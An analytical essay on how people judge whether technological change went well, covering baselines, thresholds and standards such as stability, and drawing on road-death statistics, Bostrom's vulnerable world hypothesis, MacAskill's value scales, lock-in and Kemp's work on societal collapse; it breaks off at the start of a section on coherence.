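# Judging whether technological change has gone well: the value standards behind the verdict

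## What a verdict on technological change is made of

Technological change is the process by which a society adopts new tools and techniques and rearranges its life around them. People still argue about whether farming, printing, steam power and the motor car did more good than harm. Some of these arguments are about facts, such as how many people a technology fed or killed. Others continue after both sides agree on the facts, because the two sides mean different things by "went well" or "failed".

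A verdict on technological change has five parts. The *trajectory* is the path a society takes over decades or longer as its technology and way of life change together. The *baseline* is what the judge compares that path with. The *standard* is what the judge compares them on, such as health, freedom or the capacity to survive a shock. The *threshold* is how well the trajectory must do on the standard to count as having gone well. The *standpoint* is whose values the judge applies, and from what time. Most people who judge a technology mention one or two of these parts and leave the listener to guess the rest.

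### The motor car, one part at a time

The motor car is a convenient example because researchers have estimated both how many people die on the roads and how much cars let people reach. A complete verdict might judge the trajectory of the world's road traffic from 2011 to 2025 against a baseline of 2011. The standard is road deaths per head of population, the threshold is any clear fall, and the standpoint is that of public-health officials today. On those terms, road traffic went well. The World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) reported a 21% drop in the death rate during a period when the world added more than a billion motor vehicles.

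The improvement is smaller when judged by the number of deaths instead of the rate. According to *WHO new data*, an account of the same release by the road-safety charity iRAP, the number has fallen by 9% since 2011, and crashes still killed 1.16 million people in 2025. That fall, roughly 115,000 deaths a year, is smaller than the gap between the main estimates. *Global, regional, and national burden of road injuries 1990–2023* (GBD 2023 Road Injuries Collaborators, 2026) puts deaths in 2023 at 1.34 million, with a range from 1.04 to 1.58 million. Its central estimate is 180,000 higher than the 2025 figure, though the two are for different years. A favourable verdict based on the number of deaths should therefore be tentative.

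The verdict reverses if the standard is whether benefits and harms are shared fairly. Low- and middle-income countries have around 60% of the world's vehicles but 92% of its road deaths, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026).

A standard of access reverses the verdict again, at least for people with cars. Owen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Access Across America*, calculated how many jobs a typical worker in each of 50 large American metropolitan areas could reach by car within 30 minutes, leaving at eight on a Wednesday morning. In Dallas in 2023, that worker could reach 1,296,396 jobs. By public transport, the figure was about 8,600 (Owen, Liu and Lind, 2025), so a car put about 150 times as many jobs within reach. Dallas is an extreme case. Wendell Cox, a consultant who argues against expanding public transport, used the university's data to calculate the same ratio for all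 50 areas in an article for New Geography. The average was 58, and the ratio for New York was 7.8.

A verdict can depend as much on the threshold as on the standard. United Nations member states aim to halve road deaths and serious injuries between 2021 and 2030, and a fall of 21% in fourteen years is much slower than that. The head of the WHO went further when the 2026 figures came out and said of road deaths that "none are acceptable". Hardly any country has ever met that threshold, however steeply its road deaths have fallen.

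A verdict also depends on which years and which effects the judge counts. In the United States, the road-safety trend changes with the end date. The GBD collaborators list the country among those where road injuries rose over the past decade, with data running to 2023, while AP (2026) reported that deaths fell in 2024 and 2025. Looking back to the first cars, *Car harm* (Miner, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that cars and the system around them have killed 60 to 80 million people, a figure that includes crashes of every kind of motor vehicle and some air pollution and lead exposure. A judge who attributes the harm from leaded petrol to petrol rather than to cars will judge the car more favourably. The Consilience Project, in a campaigning essay on the idea of progress, uses leaded petrol as its opening example of a side effect that people failed to count. A General Motors chemist proposed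 the lead additive in 1921 to stop engines knocking, and the last country to ban it for ordinary road use did so in 2021.

Of the parts of a verdict, people notice standpoint least. A conference abstract, *The cumulative death toll of global cultures of automobility*, describes how city dwellers, safety advocates and above all the parents of dead children fought against car crashes in the early twentieth century, seeing them as an aberration that a city need not tolerate. Later generations came to regard crashes as natural or unavoidable. The same number of deaths could seem an outrage in 1920 and a normal part of travel in 1990, and the car itself may have helped change people's values.

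These verdicts answer different questions, so they don't contradict each other. This is easy to miss when they are all stated as "the car has been good for us" or "the car has been a disaster". Miner and colleagues are unusually open about which question they are answering. They name real benefits, such as links to isolated towns and transport for some disabled people, but decline to weigh them against the deaths. Their figures support a verdict on the car's harms but not on whether its benefits outweigh them.

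### Three baselines

The 2011 baseline is an example of the most common choice, the past. The past has the great advantage of having left records, but these can be hard to interpret, as comparisons with the time before cars show. Legally Sociable's *Figures* (2012) quotes an article in which the transport researcher Eric Morris reports that horses and horse-drawn vehicles killed 200 people in New York in 1900, while cars killed 344 there in 2003. Adjusting for the city's growth, Morris put the death rate roughly 75% higher in the horse era. That margin looks too large, since the same counts and the census populations for 1900 and 2000, about 3.4 and 8 million, give a gap nearer 35%. New York is also the American city where people depend least on cars, which biases the comparison in favor of the modern era. Historians also disagree about how dangerous horses were. *miles per oat* (2008), a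 blog post on the dispute, reports that Clay McShane and Joel Tarr found horse-drawn vehicles more accident-prone than motor vehicles, vehicle for vehicle, and that Greene, another historian of the urban horse, disagrees with the more alarming death statistics.

Even with perfect figures, the past has a more serious flaw as a baseline, because conditions would have changed even without the new technology. *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (Morris 2007) describes a nineteenth-century city that would have starved without horses but was badly polluted by them. An urban planning conference on the problem gave up after three days of a scheduled ten. New York without cars in 2003 would not have been the same as New York in 1900. People who compare the present with the past also risk crediting or blaming the technology for everything else that changed in the meantime, such as better surgery for crash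 victims.

Comparing a technology with its likely alternative avoids both faults. The judge counts only the difference between what happened and what would probably have happened without the technology, or with less of it. In principle this is the right comparison for giving credit or blame, but nobody can observe the alternative. Comparing cars with buses in present-day Dallas is no substitute, because Dallas spread out as it did because its people had cars. A city that had grown up around trams would have had more jobs near its stops. The 150-to-1 ratio therefore describes what a Dallas worker loses by giving up a car today, but overstates what the car added over the city's history.

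*More Roads or Public Transit?* (Conwell, Eckert and Mobarak, 2023) measures the area from which a commuter can reach the centre in a given time, for the 109 largest cities in the United States and Europe. For journeys of 15 to 30 minutes by car, this area averages 1,160 square kilometres in American cities and 430 in European ones. By public transport, the averages are 34 and 63. Because the areas for cars are much larger than those for public transport in both places, American cities have better access overall. They also have less green space and more congestion, and car-centred cities tend to have dirtier air, more obesity and lower life expectancy. If European cities show how American cities might otherwise have developed, America did better on access and worse on health.

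That "if" is a large assumption. European cities are mostly older and denser for reasons that predate the car, so some of the difference in health may have other causes. Europeans also drive, and in the average European city the car area is still about seven times the public transport area. The comparison is therefore between places with many cars and places with somewhat fewer, and it offers no evidence about a world that never had cars.

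The third candidate is the best attainable course. Max Roser's *The world is awful. The world is much better* (Our World in Data, 2018) uses child mortality to compare the present with both the past and what is attainable. For most of history, about half of all children died before growing up. By 2021 the figure was 4.4%, a triumph compared with the past. But in the European Union it was 0.47%, which proves that a far lower rate is possible, and about five million fewer children would die each year if the whole world matched it. Roser keeps every comparison in view because people who see only the misery lose hope, and those who see only the progress grow complacent.

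The same comparison works for road deaths. The GBD collaborators estimate 7.5 deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries and 43.8 in low-income ones, even though people in rich countries suffer more road injuries per head. As a rough estimate that ignores age differences between populations, a world of eight billion people would have about 600,000 road deaths a year at the high-income rate, less than half the present toll. The difference is a fair measure of how many lives better roads, vehicles and emergency care could save.

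A baseline of this kind exposes avoidable harm that a comparison with the past hides, but what counts as "attainable" is open to interpretation. The European Union shows what rich countries with strong institutions can do, and a poor country may have no way of matching it within the period being judged. Once the judge looks beyond places that exist, they have to estimate the best attainable course. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) defines the "best feasible future" as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Nearly every real history will fall short of that standard, so a verdict of failure tells the reader little unless the judge also says how large the shortfall is.

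### Outcomes, structures and what they are good for

The standards used so far (safety, fair shares and access) are outcome standards, which test how people's lives go. A structural standard tests how a society works or makes its decisions, regardless of how lives in it currently go. A city with safe streets and excellent access does well on outcomes, but it still has a structural flaw if every journey depends on fuel from a single supplier.

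Four structural standards recur in judgements of technology. Stability is a society's capacity to avoid collapse or catastrophe and to recover from shocks. Coherence is the fit between a society's technology, institutions and values, or among the values themselves. Wisdom is good judgement about ends, limits and uncertainty, as distinct from the power to achieve ends. Steering is people's deliberate, informed influence over the large-scale direction of change.

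Philosophers distinguish final value, which a thing has if it is good for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has if it is good for what it leads to. A count of reachable jobs has instrumental value at most, because nobody wants a million jobs within half an hour's travel for their own sake. Freedom of movement is harder to classify, because one person may value it for the places it lets them reach, while another would regret losing it even if they had nowhere to go.

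Structural standards divide people in the same way. MacAskill hopes society will reach what he calls "viatopia", a state in which it can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. Viatopia would plausibly combine very low risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, open options and thoughtful collective decisions. It is a structural goal, and on this account it is valuable because of the outcomes it leads to. MacAskill expressly leaves aside whether a great future also requires a just or legitimate process for its own sake. Someone who believes it does would judge a prosperous society less favourably if its people had no say in its direction, even if having a say would have changed nothing.

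If stability matters only because it protects welfare, a judge who credits a century of welfare and then also credits the stability behind it has counted the same good twice. An instrumental standard is still useful for judging the past, because outcomes depend partly on luck. A society that ran a one-in-three risk of ruin and escaped has the same record of welfare as one that ran no risk, and a judge needs a structural standard to distinguish them.

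Agreement about means can also hide disagreement about ends. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the main theories of wellbeing (good experiences, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship) give much the same practical advice today, since money, health and education serve all of them. Brobin (2026), summarizing the essays, reports that people who agree now may therefore disagree once technology lets them pursue their final ends directly. So a broad consensus that vaccines or roads have been good for a society is weak evidence that people are judging by the same standard.

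### One value or several

A monist holds that there is only one basic value, such as happiness, and that everything else matters through it. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can't be reduced to one and can conflict. A monist about happiness would judge both the deaths cars cause and the freedom they provide by their effect on happiness. A pluralist may hold that life and freedom are different goods, so that a gain in one doesn't cancel a loss in the other, even when the gain was worth having.

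Pluralism and relativism are independent views, though people often confuse them. Relativism is the view that whether a value claim is true depends on the society or person making it. A pluralist can reject relativism by holding that liberty, security and fairness bind every society, and a relativist can reject pluralism by holding that each society has exactly one supreme value, which differs from place to place.

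Pluralism is also different from disagreement, which is only a fact about what people think. Moorhouse and MacAskill list moral outlooks that would each find a catastrophe in the present world. Many religious views would point to the spread of atheism, environmentalism to the destruction of ecosystems, and cosmopolitan ethics to the millions of children dead from preventable disease. These outlooks disagree, but one of them could still be right and the rest mistaken. Pluralism does not require disagreement either. A mother deciding whether to let her son cycle to school on a busy road can feel two values pull against each other even if no one disagrees with her.

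A pluralist can judge a technology "better for access, worse for health" and consider that answer complete, while a monist must still combine the two effects into an overall verdict. Pluralists disagree about whether such effects can always be combined, since some believe that certain values have no common scale.

### How good is good enough

The threshold for roads is a target for a given year. Writers on the long-term future set thresholds for the whole human trajectory, and the best-known comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the term "existential risk" into use in 2002. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that either extinguishes intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. A collapse from which humanity recovers therefore does not qualify, however many people it kills, and neither does a permanent but small loss of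 potential. The definition also contains a baseline, because "potential" means what humanity could have become. Bostrom is therefore comparing outcomes with an attainable course rather than the past.

MacAskill argues that avoiding existential catastrophe is not enough for the future to go well, because humanity might survive, grow rich and still end up with a small fraction of what it could have had. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all happy and free, with war replaced by bargaining and nature restored. They argue that even this could lose most of the achievable value through a flaw its inhabitants never notice, such as being far too small or resting on a mistaken idea of wellbeing.

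The two thresholds overlap. MacAskill counts any future that avoids a *near-total* loss of value this century as survival, while Bostrom counts any drastic and permanent loss as an existential catastrophe. A future permanently limited to a tenth of its potential would be survival by MacAskill's definition and could well be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's.

MacAskill sets the value of extinction at zero and the value of the best feasible future at 100%. Expected value is then the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the future if we survive. He illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best, figures close to his own views.

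| Case | Chance of survival | Worth of a surviving future | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Certain survival | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Slightly better surviving future | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Best feasible future, given survival | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Removing every risk to survival adds 2 points. Raising the worth of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% also adds 2 points, and raising it to 100% adds 72, or 36 times as much. These figures measure the room for improvement but not how hard the improvement would be to achieve, and MacAskill regards doubts on that point as the strongest argument against the whole approach.

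The result depends heavily on choosing the best feasible future as the ceiling. Suppose a more modest judge gives full marks to a future one-eighth as good as that. The same surviving future then scores 80% instead of 10%, and expected value starts at 64%. Certain survival raises it to 80%, and so does bringing the surviving future up to full marks. Changing only the top of the scale has therefore reduced the advantage from 36:1 to 1:1. A judge who would call the original surviving future a complete success sees no room to improve it, so only the chance of survival is left to raise.

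To offset a 20% risk of extinction, a surviving future has to become 25% better, whatever ceiling it is measured against. If the ceiling is the best feasible future, the surviving future starts at 10 points out of 100, so the improvement is 2.5 of the missing 90 points and looks small. Against the modest ceiling, it starts at 80, so the same 25% improvement closes the whole gap.

Part of the case for valuing a decent surviving future at only 10% is that value may behave like a product of many factors. In Brobin's example, ten factors, each at 90% of its best, multiply to about 35%. If the factors were averaged instead, the same future would score 90%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether one bad flaw spoils the rest, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think it often does.

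The percentages are defined by gambles. A future is worth 10% of the best if having it for certain is exactly as good as a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future and a nine-in-ten chance of extinction. Many people would find the certain future far better than that lottery, which commits them to a figure above 10%. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their view is not intuitively obvious when put this way, and add that hoping for a gamble to be taken is different from having the right to take it for other people. The method also requires every pair of futures to be comparable, so a pluralist who denies that they are has no single percentage to put into the sum.

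## Testing for stability: survival, recovery and the danger of permanence

Even pluralists who refuse to score whole futures in percentages usually want to know whether a society is likely to survive. Stability has wide support as a standard because almost everything else a judge might value depends on a working society. But people use the word "stability" for at least four different properties, and a society can have one without the others.

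### Four things called stability

Persistence is the simplest kind of stability. A constitution, dynasty or empire persists if it stays in place, and few have done so for long. The Cambridge collapse researcher Luke Kemp reports in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that states have lasted 326 years on average, and empires covering more than a million square kilometres only 155.

The ecologist C. S. Holling argued in a 1973 paper on ecosystems that recovery after shocks is a separate property. He used "stability" narrowly, for a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, and "resilience" for how much disturbance it can absorb while keeping the same basic relationships among its parts. One of his examples was the spruce budworm, a caterpillar in the forests of eastern Canada. During an outbreak it kills much of the mature balsam fir, and then its own numbers crash. These violent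 population swings keep fir from crowding out spruce and birch, so the forest as a whole persists. Holling also warned that managers who hold a fish stock steady to keep the catch constant can shrink the range of shocks it will survive.

A low risk of catastrophe is also different from a government's hold on power. In October 1962 the US and Soviet governments were both firmly in power. Yet Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), reports that President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two.

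The political philosopher John Rawls wanted something more demanding, which he called stability "for the right reasons". Suppose two religious groups tolerate each other only because neither can win. Their truce will last until one of them grows stronger. Rawls thought a society was stable for the right reasons when its citizens supported its basic terms as fair, each on grounds drawn from their own outlook, and would still do so if their own group came to dominate.

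Someone who says that electricity grids have made cities fragile is making a claim about recovery, and needs to know how long a city takes to restore water and food after a blackout. The complaint that a new medium has destabilised democracy usually concerns stability in Rawls's sense, because the worry is that losers no longer accept election results. Those who say that nuclear weapons have kept the peace cite persistence as evidence, since the great powers have avoided war with each other since 1945. They also need to consider the risk of catastrophe, because if the chance of nuclear war was large, relying on the weapons was a bad gamble even though the result was good.

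### Small risks, many times over

Small yearly risks add up faster than most people expect. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A society with a 0.1% chance of being destroyed each year looks fairly safe over a century, but it is more likely than not to be destroyed within a thousand years. A threshold for acceptable risk therefore means little unless the judge also states the length of the trajectory.

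The calculation assumes that the risk never changes, but over very long periods, whether the risk is falling matters more than how high it is today. Any constant risk, however small, eventually brings the chance of survival towards zero, whereas a society that starts with a risk of 0.1% a year and halves it every century has about an 82% chance of surviving forever.

States offer some evidence that real risks to persistence aren't constant. Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame* describes Kemp's dataset of 300 states from the last five thousand years, which lasted 326 years on average. If their risk of ending had been constant, it would have been about 0.3% a year at every age. Kemp found instead that the risk rose for roughly the first 200 years and then stayed high, so a state's early survival is a poor guide to its later chances. Most of these states ended without any general collapse, however,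 so their lifespans provide little evidence about catastrophe.

Assuming a single rate also hides uncertainty about the rate. Suppose a judge thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%. Averaging the two rates and treating the result as constant gives a 0.4% chance of surviving 10,000 years. Averaging the two chances of survival, which is the correct method, gives 18%, nearly all of it from the case where the yearly risk is 0.01%.

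History only partly resolves this doubt. Eighty-one years have passed since Hiroshima and Nagasaki without another nuclear attack, but a run that long would still have a one in twenty chance of happening if the yearly risk were 3.6%. Experts therefore disagree about how dangerous the Cold War was. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that puts the superpowers' chance of avoiding nuclear war below 50%, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the danger was always very low. A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety when the catastrophe would kill everyone, because anyone alive to judge the risk would see a clean record however high the risk had been.

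Finally, the formula assumes that a catastrophe is permanent. That is right for extinction, but people could recover from some wars or plagues, so the judge also needs to ask Holling's question about how much disturbance a society can absorb.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Technology may be making the trend in risk worse. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks no civilisation has yet drawn a black ball of its own, and he attributes this to luck rather than care. He does say that European ships and weapons could count as a black ball for many indigenous peoples.

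His main illustration starts from 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. A government could close physics departments and confiscate glass, but in the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are still destroyed and survivors live under constant police raids.

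The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Three features define this condition:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably solve global coordination problems when countries' vital interests are at stake.
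- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because a disaster that leaves most people alive can still be bad enough to justify drastic remedies despite reasonable objections.

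If nuclear bombs were easy to make, a few murderous people could do the damage, but Bostrom also describes routes to catastrophe that don't require such people. Military technology might give whichever side strikes first such an advantage that ordinary governments attack out of fear. Millions of people might each gain slightly from doing something that is ruinous in total, as with a version of global warming several times worse than the real one. There could also be an unforeseen accident, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet.

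He then considers four remedies. Halting technological development altogether would be nearly impossible, and permanent stagnation would itself count as an existential catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones is more promising, but it would often only buy time.

Bostrom estimates that changing people's motives so that half as many were willing to destroy civilisation would cut the risk they pose by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person or a hundred thousand to ruin the world with a future weapon. If the uncertainty about how many it would take is spread evenly over three to six factors of ten, halving the number of willing people covers only about a third of one factor.

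That leaves extremely effective policing and strong global governance, and Bostrom thinks a general defence needs both. To show what such policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which software monitors for signs of an attack. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Waiting until the danger is obvious may not work, because the system would take years to build and there might be only days of warning. But building it early and leaving it on standby would risk what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

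Bostrom claims only to have shown that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is difficult to test because it concerns what will happen "at some point" if development continues, so no period of safety, however long, could refute it. He also leaves open whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance outweigh their drawbacks, which readers who call his paper a plea for a police state often overlook. Still, his criterion for a stable world demands little. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose a solution on everyone else. Such a world could have a very low risk of catastrophe and still fail Rawls's test.

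### Keeping up the supply of safety

In *Which Future?* (2026), the physicist Michael Nielsen accepts much of this argument but thinks "is the world vulnerable?" is the wrong question, because vulnerability comes in degrees and changes over time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, he argues, bioengineering had plausibly enabled much smaller groups to cause world-changing destruction.

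How vulnerable people are also depends on the defences they already have. In an earlier essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) points out that a germ that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune, and that it matters whether a missile shield arrives before or after the missiles. He believes people will probably one day find "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to cause a catastrophe. He admits that this belief is partly intuition, which he suspects comes more easily to physicists and chemists than to economists.

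Nielsen therefore restates the problem as how a civilisation can keep supplying enough safety to flourish and defend itself, while preserving humane values. Markets supply some of this safety. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years, because crashes are immediate, visible and terrible for business. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on other people, as with polluted rivers.

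Nielsen uses fire safety as his model for handling other dangers. In 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion on building materials, codes, alarms and fire services, which make the surroundings safe for matches. Nobody tries to make a match that can't burn down a house. Nielsen worries most about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, because he expects it to speed up the discovery of dangerous techniques. He thinks making such a system obedient is like trying to make a safe match, since other people can build a system without the safeguards.

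Nielsen's standard is better than Bostrom's for judging a whole trajectory, because Nielsen insists that no society solves the problem permanently. Each new technology can raise the yearly risk again, and a society has to keep bringing it down. The physicist John von Neumann, whom Nielsen quotes, expected the same in 1955 and could recommend only "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

Nielsen's formula also rules out sacrificing everything else for safety, which matters most for surveillance. He finds surveillance in nearly every field where people have made the world safer, including fire, aviation, biology and nuclear weapons. But it gives the people who watch power over the people they watch. He would rather build protections into the technology than rely on trustworthy authorities, because a single authority that turns bad can corrupt the entire system. For example, encryption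 can let a company check orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences without reading the customer's design. Bostrom similarly suggests a system that needs the permission of several independent parties to operate. Nielsen concludes that surveillance in general can't be made safe in this way "with current understanding."

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to Bostrom's tags. In 2014 the United States spent about 1.7% of its output on fire safety, a larger share than the tags would take of world output. People accept smoke alarms because the alarms don't give anyone much power over them.

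### When the wrong thing lasts

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the worst case in a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*. Nazi rule lasted twelve years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet and Chinese regimes eased their terror after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan concluded that totalitarian rule had two great weaknesses, succession and the example of freer and richer countries abroad. Technology could remove the first by extending a dictator's life, and better surveillance would make dissent harder to organise. A world government could remove the second, since there would be no other countries. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for a thousand more, and suggested that an eternity of such rule might be worse than extinction.

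The figure is a guess, and three regimes are a small sample. North Korea does not fit his explanation well, but it is not a reassuring case either. Its rulers have twice handed power from father to son and kept totalitarian control, even with a far richer neighbour.

The same arithmetic applies to Caplan's danger as to Bostrom's. Suppose a surveillance system cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.01%, which raises the chance of surviving a thousand years from 37% to 90%. If the system also creates a 0.1% yearly chance of permanent tyranny, where there was none before, the chance of being both alive and free after a thousand years is 33%, slightly below the 37% without the system. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a judge can't assess a safety measure by its effect on survival alone.

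Permanent tyranny is an extreme form of lock-in, in which values or institutions become very hard to change, whether they are good or bad. Milder forms can arise without a tyrant, through what economists call "path-dependence", where early events narrow later choices. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because most machines had it, and manufacturers built it because most typists knew it. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that this had preserved an inferior design. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was poor, and that August Dvorak himself had been involved in some of it. QWERTY's survival doesn't show whether it was a good design, because people would have had reason to keep it either way. Dallas is a larger example. Once a city has spread out around the car, each resident has good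 reason to drive, even one who would have preferred a city built around trams.

Most lock-in has so far been temporary, since people die and technology changes. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* explains how both limits might disappear. If technological progress eventually stalls, whatever practices win in competition could stay dominant indefinitely, because no new invention would upset them. People might also fix values on purpose. Leaders who lived longer could stay in office. Advanced AI systems that made a society's main decisions and enforced its laws would not age, could store its values with error correction, and could be reset if their goals drifted.

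Some things seem worth locking in, and few people would object to a permanent end to slavery. But a European power that had fixed its values forever in 1700 would have made slavery permanent, and many of its leaders would have been confident that they were right. The case against permanence is strongest when people are least able to tell which of their own convictions will later look just as wrong.

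### Were people better off after a collapse?

Kemp criticises stability from another direction. He defines societal collapse as the rapid and lasting breakdown of several systems of power together, including government, the economy and population. He argues that the societies that collapsed were usually "Goliaths", hierarchies in which some people dominated others through violence to control their labour and energy, and that "civilisations" is too flattering a word for them. In an interview for The Great Simplification (2025), he says that such societies become unstable once they reach a high level of inequality. According to the abstract of his lecture, NDIAS's *EHUM Talk* (2023), past collapses were usually good for most people.

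One of Kemp's examples is Cahokia, a city of earth pyramids near the Mississippi that had 10,000 to 15,000 people by about 1100. One of its mounds contains 272 burials, many of them human sacrifices. One pit held 53 women, nearly all aged between 15 and 25. People began to leave within a few decades of the city's peak. Half had gone within fifty years, and just over a century after that the whole region was empty. Kemp notes that Native Americans of the area have no stories about the place. People who leave a city over two generations probably expect to live better elsewhere, but we can't tell from an abandoned site whether they did.

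Rome left far more evidence. Past Forward's *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a bookseller's summary of Kemp's argument, claims that people grew taller and healthier after the empire fell. *The People's History of Collapse*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the book, extends the claim to the collapses of the Bronze Age. Height is a reasonable measure because children who are hungry or often ill grow less.

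The largest study of Roman bones, *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk, 2019), partly supports him. It uses measurements from more than 10,000 adults who lived between 500 BC and AD 750. Few skeletons were complete, so the researchers combined the lengths of four arm and leg bones into an index of physical living standards. The index fell as Rome expanded and reached its lowest point in the late first century AD, near the height of Roman power. It then rose slowly from the second century and much faster from the fifth, when the western empire fell.

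Almost everything else they looked at moved the other way. At the empire's peak, people ate more meat and a wider range of fruit and vegetables, and had better houses and more household goods. In Egypt, family incomes rose from about twice the subsistence level at the start of the first century AD to about four times just before the plague of 165. By 301, judging by an imperial list of maximum prices, families were living only just above subsistence.

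Jongman and colleagues think disease is the most likely explanation. Rome had about a million inhabitants, and roads and shipping carried infections between crowded cities. The population later fell, and people had less but were healthier. If they are right, the bones improved largely because fewer people lived close together, and escape from domination may have had little to do with it. The recovery also began about three centuries before the western empire ended, which fits this explanation.

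Burial customs may also distort the index. Until the early or middle first century AD, many Romans, perhaps especially the rich, cremated their dead, and cremation leaves no bones to measure. Jongman and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend, since class would have to have mattered more than period. Their argument gives some reason for doubt but doesn't rule the explanation out, because the rich probably ate much better than the poor in any premodern century.

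Two studies of skeletons from Britain differ on when people grew taller. In *Heights across the Last 2,000 Years in England* (2018), Galofré-Vilà, Hinde and Guntupalli found that heights rose under Roman rule and fell in the early Middle Ages. The University of Oxford's *Highs and lows of an Englishman's average height over 2000 years* reports that men's average height rose from 167 to 170 centimetres under the Romans. Jongman and colleagues object that the 2018 study has only three observations for the Roman period. Their own British index was flat until AD 250, dipped for a century, and then rose from 350 to 550, a period that includes the last sixty years of Roman rule. They add that immigration from the continent may account for some of the rise. The eastern Mediterranean, where Roman government survived, shows no such improvement in late antiquity. That contrast gives Kemp little support,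 because it rests on only a few skeletons, most of them from modern Israel.

Historians remain divided. Book and Sword's *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire*, a blog post, takes the bones as proof that something went terribly wrong with human health under Rome, and says Bret Devereaux was the first ancient historian its author had met who denied it. There is less evidence on the Bronze Age, and Devereaux (2026), in *The Late Bronze Age Collapse, A Very Brief Introduction*, stresses that almost all of it is archaeological, apart from scattered inscriptions. Kemp acknowledges that many archaeologists prefer to speak of "transformation", since some people barely noticed a collapse. Roman Britain lost its towns and currency, but an aristocrat in southern France might have seen little change except in who collected the taxes.

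Even perfect measurements of height would not show what happened to those who starved or fled as the city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000. The bones belong to people who reached adulthood, many of them born long after the collapse. The great-grandchildren of those who lived through it could judge the collapse favourably even though their ancestors did not. Long bones also don't measure freedom, which matters at least as much to Kemp's case as health does. The Roman evidence supports only the conclusion that a great and long-lived empire could be bad for its people's health, and that many of those who came after it were physically better off but materially poorer.

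Kemp takes a favourable view of past collapses but expects a modern one to be far worse. A farmer who left Cahokia could grow maize somewhere else, but few people today could feed themselves if trade and government failed. A modern state that collapsed could also leave nuclear weapons behind.

### What is being kept stable

None of this makes a good case for valuing persistence for its own sake. The philosopher G. A. Cohen may have made the best attempt. He argued that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something slightly better. That can be a reason to keep a village's old way of life. But the argument applies only to things that are already valuable, so it gives no reason to preserve a slave market just because it is old.

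Whether resilience is good also depends on what is resilient. A dictatorship that quickly recovers from every uprising is resilient, but its subjects would be better off if it weren't.

Avoiding catastrophe comes closest to being good in all circumstances, but it has an exception. On MacAskill's scale, where extinction counts as zero, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 100% adds 2 points if the surviving future is worth 10. If that future is a permanent tyranny worth minus 10, the same improvement subtracts 2. Most people think the available futures are better than extinction, so in practice they are right to want a lower risk of it. But this depends on a judgement about what will survive, and in Caplan's scenario that judgement would be wrong.

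Only Rawls's version of stability is partly good by definition, because a society can't have it unless its members freely accept its terms as fair. It is also the hardest to observe, because a truce between groups that are biding their time can look exactly like a settled peace from outside.

Anyone judging technological change can therefore give substantial credit for a falling risk of ruin and for the ability to recover, if the society being protected is tolerable and its people can still change it. How long its institutions have lasted deserves very little credit on its own, and may count against them if nobody can remove the government.

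## Testing for coherence: whether technology, institutions and values fit together

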